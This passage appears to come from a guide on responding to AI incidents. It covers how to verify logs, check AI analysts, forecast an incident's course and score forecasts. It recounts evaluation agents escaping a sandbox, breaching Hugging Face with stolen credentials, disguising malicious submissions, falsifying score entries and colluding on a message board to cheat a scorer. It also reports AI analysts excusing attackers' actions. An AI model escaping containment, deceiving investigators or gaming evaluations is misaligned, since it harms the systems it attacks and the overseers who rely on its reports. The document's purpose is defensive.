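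A false entry is harder to maintain when other people hold records of the same event. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents on 13 July. OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to the same day, and the transcripts support this. Investigators can also check an agent's results against its written reasoning in the same transcript. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so an agent could fake a result and then write that the fake had worked. This check may be less useful in future incidents, since other agents may be more careful about what they write down.

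An authentic log can still mislead investigators if the actions it records were meant to deceive. Agents attacking Hugging Face gave malicious submissions bland descriptions, such as temporary network diagnostics, which could mislead an investigator who trusted them. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its log.

Names also need checking. Agents on the board chose their own, and the researchers were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. A fuller set of transcripts let them trace almost any message to its author, and they found that the names were usually reliable. On 13 July some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The researchers later matched about 430 messages signed by the end of that day to 19 identities. A valid signature shows that the sender held the key, but not that the message is correct.

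### Reconstructing when things happened

To estimate the times missing from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues used moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example after asking its computer for the date. They assumed that all steps between two such moments took equally long.

They tested this by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy, however, because known times tend to come in clusters, and a time with close neighbours is easier to estimate.

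The exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions were a better check because they came from outside the method. The agent had seen the time at ten of these actions, and the estimates for those matched to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes. But ten is a small sample. If it was random, large errors could still affect about a quarter of the in-between estimates. The researchers expect most errors to be small, but they expect some to be hours long near the start or end of a transcript or in long stretches without a known time.

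An estimate that is usually right to within a few minutes is good enough to show that the attack grew on 11 July, but it may not show which of two agents made a discovery first. The researchers found that at least three agents seemed to have falsified an entry before another agent announced a working method. They suggest that the earlier methods spread less because nobody packaged them for others to use, but say the times may also be wrong. One falsified entry appeared to be older than the board, which they think is probably an error. A timeline should therefore give a range for each estimated time, and responders shouldn't infer cause from order when the ranges overlap.

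### AI systems as analysts

Evidence on this scale is very hard to read without AI. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to several million tokens. Both major investigations therefore relied on AI systems, though they used different models and ran into different problems.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that hosted models had refused Hugging Face's requests. The company instead ran analysis agents based on GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The agents went through the log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, extract signs of compromise that others could search for and list the credentials the attackers had touched. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible, but its disclosure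 gives no error rate. Speed was especially valuable for the credentials, because an attacker can keep using a stolen password until someone replaces it.

The METR and Redwood researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Copies of the model, often directing further copies, searched the whole set of transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers read selected passages and checked what they could, but Wijk and colleagues admit that they often had to defer to the model. They recorded several kinds of error, and each suggests a check:

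| Problem | What happened | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | An AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time | Compare the chart's total with a count from the source |
| Invented differences | Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist | Ask for the exact record behind each claim and open it |
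| Charitable reading | A summary failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive | Have a reader judge the action without seeing the agent's justification |
| Missed falsification | An early search for deception did not find the falsified entries | Search again with different wording, and include known examples |
| False alarms | A search for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real | Have a person read every hit when there are few |

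The charitable reading is the most worrying of these. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the summary, it replied that the first analyst may have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the action. The reviewer had treated the attackers' approval of each other as permission. Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence, like an overlap between two dependent detectors.

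The researchers also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw no specific case of it, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading the transcripts might make the model more likely to side with the agents in them. A model from another developer would have made a better second reader. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 could run inside OpenAI's network, so the transcripts would not have to leave it.

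This affects how much weight to give the revised motive for the attack. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and tagged every motive it found. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to inspect these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

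Hugging Face's account was therefore closer to the truth than the later correction might suggest. Schneier quotes the company as believing that the entire intrusion was an attempt "to cheat the evaluation", which is true whether the agents wanted solutions or wanted to fool the scorer. The evidence better supports a narrower correction, that learning about the scorer mattered more to most agents than finding answers.

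Automated searches are especially unreliable for rare behaviour. Suppose 10 of 1,300 transcripts contain some behaviour, and a search catches 90 per cent of real cases while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the other transcripts. It will return nine real cases and about 26 false ones. Although the search sounds accurate, a team that reports "35 agents did this" will be giving more than three times the true number.

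Reading the hits removes false alarms but does not find the cases the search missed. To find those, someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If 60 unflagged transcripts were all clean, then by the rule of three up to 5 per cent of the unflagged ones could still contain the behaviour. For the falsified transcripts, that could mean about 60 more, and a true share of about 12 per cent instead of 7. Few teams could read 60 transcripts of this length in full. They could read 60 randomly chosen stretches instead, but the 5 per cent limit would then apply to stretches, not whole transcripts.

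Teams can also test an AI analyst ahead of time by giving it the records of an old incident whose cause they know. They can then score the cause it names, the evidence it cites and the important facts it leaves out. The model should be unlikely to have read about the incident in training. Some tests should use records that don't contain enough evidence for anyone to work out the cause. If every test had an answer, a model that always answers confidently would score too well.

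### When a fast answer is good enough

Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their AI analysts made, but that a similar investigation in six days would have been completely infeasible without AI. Responders face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy under even more time pressure, because the incident may still be growing while they read.

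How much to check depends on what the team will do with the answer. If an AI analyst lists 200 credentials that an attacker may have stolen, staff can start replacing them at once. Replacing one unnecessarily takes a few minutes, while a day of checking could give the attacker another day of access. If the analyst reports that the attacker took no customer data, the company should check further before repeating the claim, because a single missed record could disprove it.

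Claims that something is absent or finished need the slowest checks. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had wrongly reported that the research model's family was no longer running. Someone could have tested the report by taking an independent list, such as every machine then using power, and checking which model each machine was running. This could catch a low-traffic version, which is easy to overlook in a list of active projects but would still be running on a machine.

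For important findings, a team could use the following routine:

1. Write down the claim and the decision that depends on it.
2. Count the records before any model reads them. Look for missing hours, transcripts that stop suddenly and totals that disagree.
3. Choose about 60 events at random from a source that somebody else controls and trace them to the records. With no misses, at most about 5 per cent are missing.
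4. Note who could have altered each record before it was copied. Where the suspect could have, look for confirmation elsewhere.
5. Give the records to two models from different developers. Add a few invented events to a working copy, never to the original, and see whether both models find them. Tell both to treat everything in the records as evidence, because attackers' messages can contain instructions that an AI analyst might follow.
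6. Have a person open the original record behind every claim that could change the decision.
7. Have a person read some random stretches that neither model flagged.
8. Write the results beside the claim in the situational model.

The entry might read: "We found no sign that customer data left the network. We traced all 60 sampled transfers. The attacker could not write to this log. One model found all five invented events and the other found four. Nobody has checked the backup servers yet." The next shift would then start by checking the backup servers.

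The routine is a proposal, and a small team won't manage all of it in the first hours. Steps 2 and 4 need little more than a spreadsheet and someone who knows the systems, so they can begin immediately. Tracing 60 events may take an afternoon if another company has to supply the list, so it helps to ask for the list early.

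## Forecasting what the incident will do next

A situational model that has passed these checks still describes the past. Responders also need to know what is likely to happen next so they can decide whether to call in a night shift, whom to warn and how long they can wait for better evidence. A forecast like "It may get worse" is too vague to help much. A useful forecast includes a quantity or event that someone can check later, a deadline, a probability or range, and the action responders are assumed to take.

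Six kinds of forecast are especially likely to help. The table gives an example of each for the refund case at 7 a.m. The numbers are invented.

| Forecast | Example | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | If the agent can still make payments, it will pay 300 to 3,000 more refunds by noon (80 per cent range) | Whether to cut the agent off before anyone knows the cause |
| Time to the next harm | If the payment firm does nothing, there is a 50 per cent chance that a fraudster moves refunded money abroad by 10 a.m. | Whom to telephone first |
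| Further victims | If the developer sends no warning, there is a 60 per cent chance that another retailer reports the same trick by 6 p.m. | Whether to warn others before the diagnosis is certain |
| Effect of containment | If staff only ban the known customers, there is a 35 per cent chance that refunds fall below 10 an hour by 9 a.m. If they remove the agent's payment permission, the chance is 97 per cent | Which measure to choose |
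| Recurrence | If the retailer restores the agent on Monday with a new filter, there is a 25 per cent chance of more than 50 improper refunds within a week | Whether to restart, and with what limits |
| Time until a key fact is known | If an engineer starts now, there is an 80 per cent chance of knowing by 11 a.m. whether the update is to blame | Whether to wait |

The forecast range for spread is wide because the cause is still unknown. The lower end assumes the current rate continues, and the upper end allows for customers copying a trick.

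Teams can easily forget to forecast when they will learn a key fact. ITWeb's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* reported that, after the July intrusion, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected partner or customer data. A customer deciding whether to replace its credentials would have wanted to know whether to expect an answer in two days or two weeks.

The containment row has two conditional forecasts, one for each action responders are choosing between. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if someone takes a stated action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome.

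Past incidents can mislead people who make conditional forecasts. If companies shut agents down only in their worst incidents, the records will show heavy losses after shutdowns, and a careless reader might conclude that shutdowns cause losses. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from Astral Codex Ten, calls this confusion between "if" and "because" a known flaw of conditional questions. To reduce it, responders can compare incidents that looked equally serious when someone had to decide whether to shut the agent down.

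### Working out the present level first

Responders need to know how bad the incident is now before they can project its growth, but the latest counts are nearly always too low because some reports haven't arrived yet. A nowcast is an estimate of the current situation that corrects for these late reports.

Suppose a developer is tracking accounts that people open to misuse its model. From earlier weeks, it knows that its detectors find 40 per cent of these accounts on the day they start, 70 per cent by the end of the next day, 90 per cent by the third day and all of them by the fourth. On Thursday evening, staff divide each day's count by the share they would normally have found by then:

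| Day the accounts started | Found so far | Share normally found by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Tuesday | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| Wednesday | 28 | 70% | 40 |
| Thursday | 24 | 40% | 60 |

The corrected counts tripled in three days, growing by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, a day, although the raw counts seem to show that misuse peaked on Wednesday. If that growth continues, about 60 × 3^(1/3) ≈ 87 new accounts will start on Friday. Staff should plan for all 87, even though they will see only about 35 of them that evening.

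By Friday evening, the raw counts for Monday through Friday should be 20, 30, 36, 42 and 35. Misuse will again appear to have peaked, this time on Thursday. As long as misuse keeps growing steadily like this, the false peak will move one day later each day.

The estimate for Thursday depends on only 24 accounts. Because the detectors could have caught more or fewer by chance, the true total could plausibly be from 40 to 80. Repeating the growth calculation with those two figures gives a range of about 50 to 130 for Friday.

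Even that range depends on the detection percentages, which may be wrong. If an engineer improved the detectors on Thursday morning so that they caught 60 per cent of new accounts on the first day, 24 accounts would imply a total of 40, and growth might have stopped. If the fraudsters had learned to avoid detection, the true total would be higher than 60. The correction also covers only accounts that the detectors will eventually find. To estimate how many they will never find, the team would need something like the overlap estimate for the fraud ring.

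Nowcasts are less useful when reports take months to arrive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied nowcasting to a public database of AI incidents. In their data on self-driving vehicles, the average reporting delay was 170 days, so recent counts reveal very little about the current month. They concluded that statistical models alone were inadequate and proposed that expert panels use the models' output to judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or routine. However, they were studying long-term trends, and a developer's own detectors can report much faster.

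### How far ahead growth can be projected

The Friday figure comes from a short-run growth model, which multiplies the latest level by the same factor for each day ahead, so errors in the factor compound. For the following Thursday, the model gives about 780 new accounts, with a range of roughly 200 to 2,000.

The model also assumes that the causes of the growth stay the same. But fraudsters may run out of stolen cards, a news story may attract imitators, or the developer may block the trick. AI incidents can also end suddenly. A growth curve fitted on the evening of 11 July to the attack on Hugging Face would not have predicted that a large share of the agents would stop together a few hours later.

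The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa produced a famous example of projecting too far. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published that September for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), projected cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The researchers used a spreadsheet model that moved people through stages of infection and divided patients into those in treatment units, those isolated reasonably safely elsewhere and those at home without effective isolation. They fitted it to cases reported up to late August and ran it forward, assuming that nobody added interventions or changed their behaviour. It projected about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases.

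CDC staff later compared some of the projections with the numbers reported:

| Country and date | Projected total cases | Reported total cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September 2014 | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September 2014 | 1,505 | 1,620 |
| Liberia, 31 October 2014 | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December 2014 | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December 2014 | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

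After about two weeks, both projections were within 9 per cent of the reported figure. By the end of December, the Liberia projection was 28 times too high, according to figures in CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015). Meltzer and colleagues had warned that three months might be a better limit for such projections than the nearly five months theirs covered. The Liberia projection was already 3.5 times too high after two months, so even a three-month limit would have been too long there.

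CDC's defence is that the early estimates showed what could happen if nobody acted, and many people did act. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, used the same model to estimate that isolating patients in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October prevented about 9,100 cases. But the gap between the projected and reported totals was about 16,500. Something else would have to explain the remaining 7,400 or so, such as earlier changes in behaviour, unreported cases or an error in the projection.

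Sierra Leone is harder to explain this way, because it reported more cases than the model projected would occur without new interventions. Better reporting could account for the excess, since CDC had meanwhile lowered its correction for unreported cases there from a factor of 2.5 to 2. But then the response would seem to have prevented almost no cases, so the projection was probably too low.

The projections may still have done a lot of good. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's part in the response, credits them with making the response faster and larger. The most useful were probably those that showed the effect of delay. If health workers began to expand isolation on 23 September, the model gave a peak of 1,335 new cases a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and with another month's delay the model gave 10,184 new cases on the last day modelled. These figures were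 based on an action that governments could take, while the 1.4 million figure assumed that nobody would do anything new for months. AI responders who publish a worst case should state its assumption in the same sentence and give a second figure for the response they plan.

Other forecasters also struggled to see that Liberia's epidemic had peaked. CDC later put the peak in mid-September, at about 600 cases a week. In October, *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* still forecast that most of the epidemic was yet to come. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, made new forecasts every week and by the end of October had found some evidence of slower growth in Liberia.

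In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019), Funk, Camacho and colleagues tested how far ahead their own weekly forecasts had been reliable. The forecasts covered the part of Sierra Leone where their model helped to plan hospital beds. The best version of the model gave trustworthy ranges one or two weeks ahead and poor ones from four weeks. The version they had published during the epidemic was unreliable even at one week, which they would have noticed if they had scored it as they went. They also compared the best version with a rule that repeated the current week's figure. The model's average error was smaller than the rule's one week ahead (42 cases against 47) but larger three weeks ahead (93 against 71).

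Forecasts will probably stay reliable for much less time in a fast AI incident. Ebola cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days, so CDC's successful two-week projections covered less than one doubling. The misuse accounts in the invented example double in just under two days. By that rough comparison, the team could project their number a day or so ahead with some confidence, but not a week.

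### A forecast that a live response team used

In late 2017, diphtheria spread through camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a treatment centre there and sent daily patient lists, without names, to modellers in London. In *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals*, Finger, Funk and colleagues (2019) describe the four forecasts they sent back in December.

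They corrected recent counts with the method in the example above. Typically, 31 per cent of cases had reached the centre within one day of the first symptoms, 61 per cent within two days and 84 per cent within three. They then fitted a transmission model to the corrected counts and simulated the next two weeks. The figures below come from a later run with the final version of the model, so MSF may have seen somewhat different figures.

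| Date of forecast | Cases forecast | 95 per cent range | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 303 on 19 December, at the peak in the worst-affected camp | 122–599 | 54 |
| 20 December | 912 by the end of the year | 367–2,183 | 616 |
| 26 December | 270 by the end of the year | 124–583 | 252 |

The first forecast missed badly because the outbreak had already peaked on 10 December. The modellers knew that late reports could make cases appear to fall, so they chose assumptions that guarded against a false decline. As a result, they missed a real decline, which is the opposite of the mistake a manager makes by believing the misuse accounts peaked on Wednesday. When the modellers later loosened those assumptions, the model did detect the peak, but only by relying on the newest and least trustworthy data. Patients had also begun to reach the centre sooner, which inflated the corrected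 counts, just as a better detector would inflate Thursday's 60.

The daily counts alone can't show which mistake a team is making. Responders can check whether the delays have changed in the past few days and look for a second measure that the delays don't affect. In the refund case, they could use the payment firm's total for money paid out.

The first forecast implied that MSF would need 316 beds, with a range of 197 to 499. In mid-December, MSF decided to provide 100 and keep watching the forecasts. It also treated mild cases outside hospital, and the beds never ran out. The forecast showed MSF that demand could be high, but providing all 316 beds would have wasted scarce staff and money. The forecast also arrived a month after the first reported case. AI responders won't have that long, so a developer should measure its detection delays and arrange access to the data before an incident.

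### Precedents, scenarios and pooled judgement

Responders can use a reference class, a set of similar past events, for questions that daily counts do little to answer, such as whether a repair will hold. Suppose they find eight cases in which a developer repaired a test environment and resumed testing, and agents escaped again within a month in two of them. A common estimate for small samples is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of recurrences in *n* cases. In this example, the estimate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 per cent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 7 to 60 per cent.

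Reference classes for AI incidents are only beginning to form. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon after the July attack that their models had also reached outside networks during internal tests. Responders can't calculate a rate from those disclosures unless they know how many similar tests stayed contained. They also have to decide what counts as one case, because one runaway test can breach many systems. For example, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that agents from four developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, which doesn't tell responders how many separate incidents occurred. Reference classes also go out of date when new models are more capable than the ones in the records.

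Scenarios are more useful when what happens next depends on an unknown cause. The team takes its list of rival explanations, writes a short account of what would follow from each, and assigns someone to watch for an early sign of each. In the refund case, a public post of the trick sentence would point to customers copying it, similar errors at other retailers would point to the update, and payments above the old cap would suggest that the agent had raised its own limit.

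Scenario planning fails when no scenario matches what actually happens, or when nobody knows which signs to watch for. For cases where people can no longer control an AI system, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. An AI system working against the responders may also change its behaviour once they react, so each scenario should cover what it might do after containment begins.

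Teams can draft some scenarios before an incident. Wasil and colleagues propose that the US government write plans for specific AI emergencies and define what would trigger each plan. The Harvard Gazette article describes a similar exercise, in which researchers imagined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack and worked backwards to its likely causes. Responders would still have to adapt such drafts to the evidence from the incident.

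Sometimes the best available evidence is the judgement of people who know the systems. The team can pool their judgement by having each person first make an estimate privately, as it does for rival explanations. Suppose five people estimate Friday's new misuse accounts at 60, 80, 90, 120 and 400. The median is 90, but the estimate of 400 raises the mean to 150. The team can use the median for now, but it should ask the person who wrote 400 why, since they may know something the others don't. Everyone then revises their estimate privately. The process takes perhaps 20 minutes. It won't correct a false belief that all five share.

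Outsiders can help with forecasting if the developer has arranged their access in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that AI companies might call on outside experts they have already vetted. Combining forecasts from several models can also help. Funk and colleagues cite a forecasting contest based on simulated Ebola outbreaks, in which combined forecasts beat every individual model.

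AI forecasters could make pooling much faster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In a trial for the post, an AI system answered a new question about respiratory infections in five minutes and gave reasons. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with a company that sells such systems reports that they now roughly match skilled people on a standard benchmark. He also finds them sometimes overconfident and prone to mistakes in probability.

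The evidence for AI forecasters is weakest on conditional questions, which are the ones incident responders most need answered. In a trial about a year before the first Astral Codex Ten post, AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. They also can't use private logs unless someone shares them. For now, AI forecasters are probably best used to add one more estimate to the pool and to find precedents quickly.

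### Forecasting during real AI incidents

There is little public evidence that anyone makes such forecasts while an AI incident is under way. A limited search found no AI developer, government AI security institute or forecasting group that had published a probability and a deadline for what a live incident would do next. Some may forecast privately.

The public statements that come closest to forecasts are vague. After the July attack, OpenAI said it expected AI-based cyberattacks to become commonplace, according to ITWeb, but the report gives no number or date. Experts told CBS News that more dangerous swarms of agents were likely unless safety measures improved. That warning includes a condition, but no deadline and no number of swarms that would confirm it.

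Responders make forecasts whether or not they write them down. When on-call staff at OpenAI let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, they assumed it would do no serious harm. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, it assumed the repair would hold. Suppose someone had written that day, "If we resume now, there is a 95 per cent chance that no agent reaches the internet within a week." Agents reached it shortly after midnight. A written forecast would have given somebody a reason to watch for this and given colleagues a claim to challenge. Anyone asked to justify the 95 per cent might have looked for earlier escapes and learned about the message board.

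### When nothing like it has happened before

Sceptics object that a new kind of incident has no base rate, meaning no record of how often similar events turned out badly. They argue that any probability is therefore a guess, and that writing it as a number makes it look like a measurement. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes a similar complaint about estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

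This objection applies strongly to forecasts of distant, unprecedented outcomes, but much less to most of the forecasts in the table at the start of this section, because a new incident has many familiar parts. No AI agents had attacked Hugging Face before July 2026, but companies have plenty of experience with how long it takes to replace stolen passwords, how quickly a vendor sends its logs and how often a rushed repair fails. The incident also soon produces its own data, and four days of counts were enough to make a rough forecast for the fifth.

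Harford describes a partial answer for larger risks too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for testing experts' predictions, wants forecasts to have an objective measure and a deadline. He now works on a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe the smaller losses, which may be evidence about the risk of larger ones. For AI incidents, a developer could forecast how often agents will make forbidden network connections. Those are common enough to count, although a low count wouldn't rule out a rare and much worse escape.

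False precision is easier to fix. A team can round its numbers, give ranges and state the basis for each, for example "about 30 per cent, from eight loosely similar cases" or "somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent, a guess by three engineers". Replacing the number with "possible" would leave the guess just as uncertain, and one manager might read the word as 5 per cent and another as 50. If the team would have to invent even a wide range, as it might for an AI system that copies itself to unknown machines, it can leave the probability blank, describe the scenario and assign someone to watch for its first sign.

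## Comparing forecasts with observations

On Thursday evening, the developer tracking misuse accounts forecast that about 87 new ones would start on Friday. Suppose that at midnight the developer blocks the trick fraudsters use to open them, and that by Friday evening its detectors have found 22 accounts opened that day. Staff can't tell whether 22 is good news unless they know what they predicted, what they assumed, and how many accounts they should have found by then.

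### Keeping a forecast log

A forecast log keeps those facts together. The developer's might look like this:

| Made | Forecast | Evidence used | Assumed action | Result | Reason for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 6 p.m. | 87 accounts start on Friday (range 50–130); detectors find about 35 by 6 p.m. | Counts from Monday to Thursday, corrected for late detection | None | No score: staff acted at midnight | First forecast |
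| Thursday, 10 p.m. | 35 accounts start on Friday; detectors find about 14 by 6 p.m. | In tests, the block stopped 60 per cent of attempts | Block from midnight | 22 found | New action |
| Friday, 7 p.m. | Detectors find about 39 of Friday's accounts by 6 p.m. on Saturday | Friday's count of 22 | Block stays in place | Due Saturday | New evidence |

A team should not edit an old row. If it changes its mind, it should add a new row and state whether it has new evidence, has taken a new action or has found a mistake.

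The closest published example from an AI developer concerns a product release, not an incident. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways after its public release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply and counted the bad replies. They registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April they registered new forecasts from an improved method, the day before they looked at what had happened.

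The researchers compared their forecasts with a simple rule, that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. On average, the March forecasts did worse than the rule and the April forecasts did better. They then found that someone had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better than it was. After they corrected the figures, the rule again did better. None of these differences was statistically significant. Someone who saw only the April version might have concluded that the method did better than the rule, but the dated versions show how fragile that result was.

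### Comparing counts of the same age

The detectors normally find only 40 per cent of a day's accounts by that evening, so Friday's 22 should be compared with 35, which is 40 per cent of the forecast of 87. Comparing it with the full 87 would wrongly suggest that misuse had fallen by three-quarters.

The team should take the same care with trends, because by Friday evening the detectors have had five days to find Monday's accounts but only one to find Friday's. It should compare how many of each day's accounts it had found by that same evening. Those counts were 8 on Monday, 12 on Tuesday, 16 on Wednesday, 24 on Thursday and 22 on Friday. Growth seems to have stopped, but the count has not dropped to 14.

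The team can make this comparison only if it kept the earlier counts. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that stores each figure with the date of the events and the date the database issued the figure, so anyone can look up what people knew on a given day. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* uses past revisions to predict the final value of a new count, with a range.

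A team that tests a new forecasting method on an old incident should also use only the records that were available at the time. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* notes that economists have long known this, while epidemic forecasters often overlook it. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives a simple example. If a warning sign appears two weeks before cases rise but takes a week to reach anyone, it gives one week's warning, though an analyst working from the finished data would count two.

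### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose the team gave a 90 per cent chance that the block would be live by midnight, a 70 per cent chance that Friday's first count would be below 20, and a 20 per cent chance that a journalist would ask about the fraud by Friday evening. Only the first of these events happened.

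| Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | No (0) | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.18 |

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. The team did better than 0.25, but one forecast accounts for nearly all of its score. If the detectors had found 19 accounts instead of 22, the score would have been about 0.05.

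The Brier score is based on squared differences, so it is not very sensitive to errors about rare events. Williams and colleagues' worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Yet the squared difference is only about one ten-millionth. For their main tests, they used a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed count, which penalises such errors far more heavily. Responders who forecast a rare but catastrophic event should also use this kind of score.

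The usual check for ranges is coverage, meaning how often the result falls inside. A team's 80 per cent ranges should contain about 80 per cent of the results. Coverage alone favours wide ranges, since a range from zero to a million will nearly always contain the result. The interval score therefore adds a range's width to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearest end. If the result is 22, a range of 20 to 50 scores 30, which is its width. A range of 30 to 40 scores 90, which is 10 for its width plus 80 for missing by 8.

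One incident gives a team too few forecasts to establish whether it is well calibrated. If its 80 per cent ranges capture only 60 per cent of results, there is still a 17 per cent chance that at least eight of its next ten ranges will contain the result, making the team look well calibrated. A team whose ranges are accurate has a 12 per cent chance of capturing six or fewer results out of ten. Estimating coverage to within about 10 percentage points takes around 60 independent forecasts, and forecasts from one incident are rarely independent. For example, if the team is wrong about how the fraudsters get in, its forecasts for Friday, Saturday and Sunday may all be wrong for the same reason.

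### What 22 accounts could mean

A single count can still be evidence about what the block did. If accounts start independently of one another, the number found should roughly follow a Poisson distribution. When the expected count is λ, the chance of finding exactly *k* is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

The team expected 14 if the block worked and 35 if it failed. The chance of finding exactly 22 is about 1.2 per cent in the first case and about 0.5 per cent in the second. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 to 1 in favour of success. If the team thought success and failure equally likely beforehand, the probability of success rises to 70 per cent under Bayes' rule.

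But neither explanation fits well. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value, so 22 is about 2.1 standard deviations above 14 and 2.2 below 35. The 70 per cent figure holds only if one of the two explanations is right, and a count this far from both expected values suggests that the list is missing an explanation.

Partial containment is an obvious candidate. Suppose the block reached only half of the sign-up servers. The unblocked half would then produce about 17.5 visible accounts and the blocked half about 7, for a total of 24.5. If the team had initially considered all three explanations equally likely, this one would now have a probability of about 81 per cent.

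That number overstates the support for the engineer's explanation, because the engineer thought of the explanation after seeing the count, and people can nearly always find one that fits a single number. The explanation is good mainly because staff can test it. The release records should show which servers received the block, and if the explanation is right, most of the 22 accounts should have come through the others.

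The team may also have treated its predictions as more exact than they were. Its original range of 50 to 130 accounts implies that detectors would find between 20 and 52 by Friday evening if the block failed, so 22 is just inside the predicted range. Fraudsters may also open accounts in batches, which would make daily counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. If both predictions are about as uncertain as the original range suggests, the likelihood ratio falls close to 1 to 1, and the team learned very little about whether the block worked. It should be easier to tell by Saturday evening, when detectors are expected to have found about 61 of Friday's accounts if the block failed, 24 if it worked and 43 if it reached half the servers.

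### When the count falls but the misuse doesn't

The count could also be low because detection got worse. If the block kept staff so busy that they reviewed fewer alerts, the share found on the first day might have dropped from 40 to 25 per cent. In that case, 87 new accounts would produce about 22 detections, and the block would have had no effect. The fraudsters may also have noticed the block and moved somewhere the detectors don't cover.

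The team can separate these possibilities with evidence that doesn't depend on its usual detectors:

| What changed on Friday | Share of planted test accounts caught | Fraud losses seen by payment firms | Where the misuse appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block reduced misuse | About 40 per cent | Fall | Nowhere new |
| Staff reviewed fewer alerts | Well below 40 per cent | Keep rising | The same places, found later |
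| Fraudsters disguised their accounts | About 40 per cent | Keep rising | The same product, through victims' complaints |
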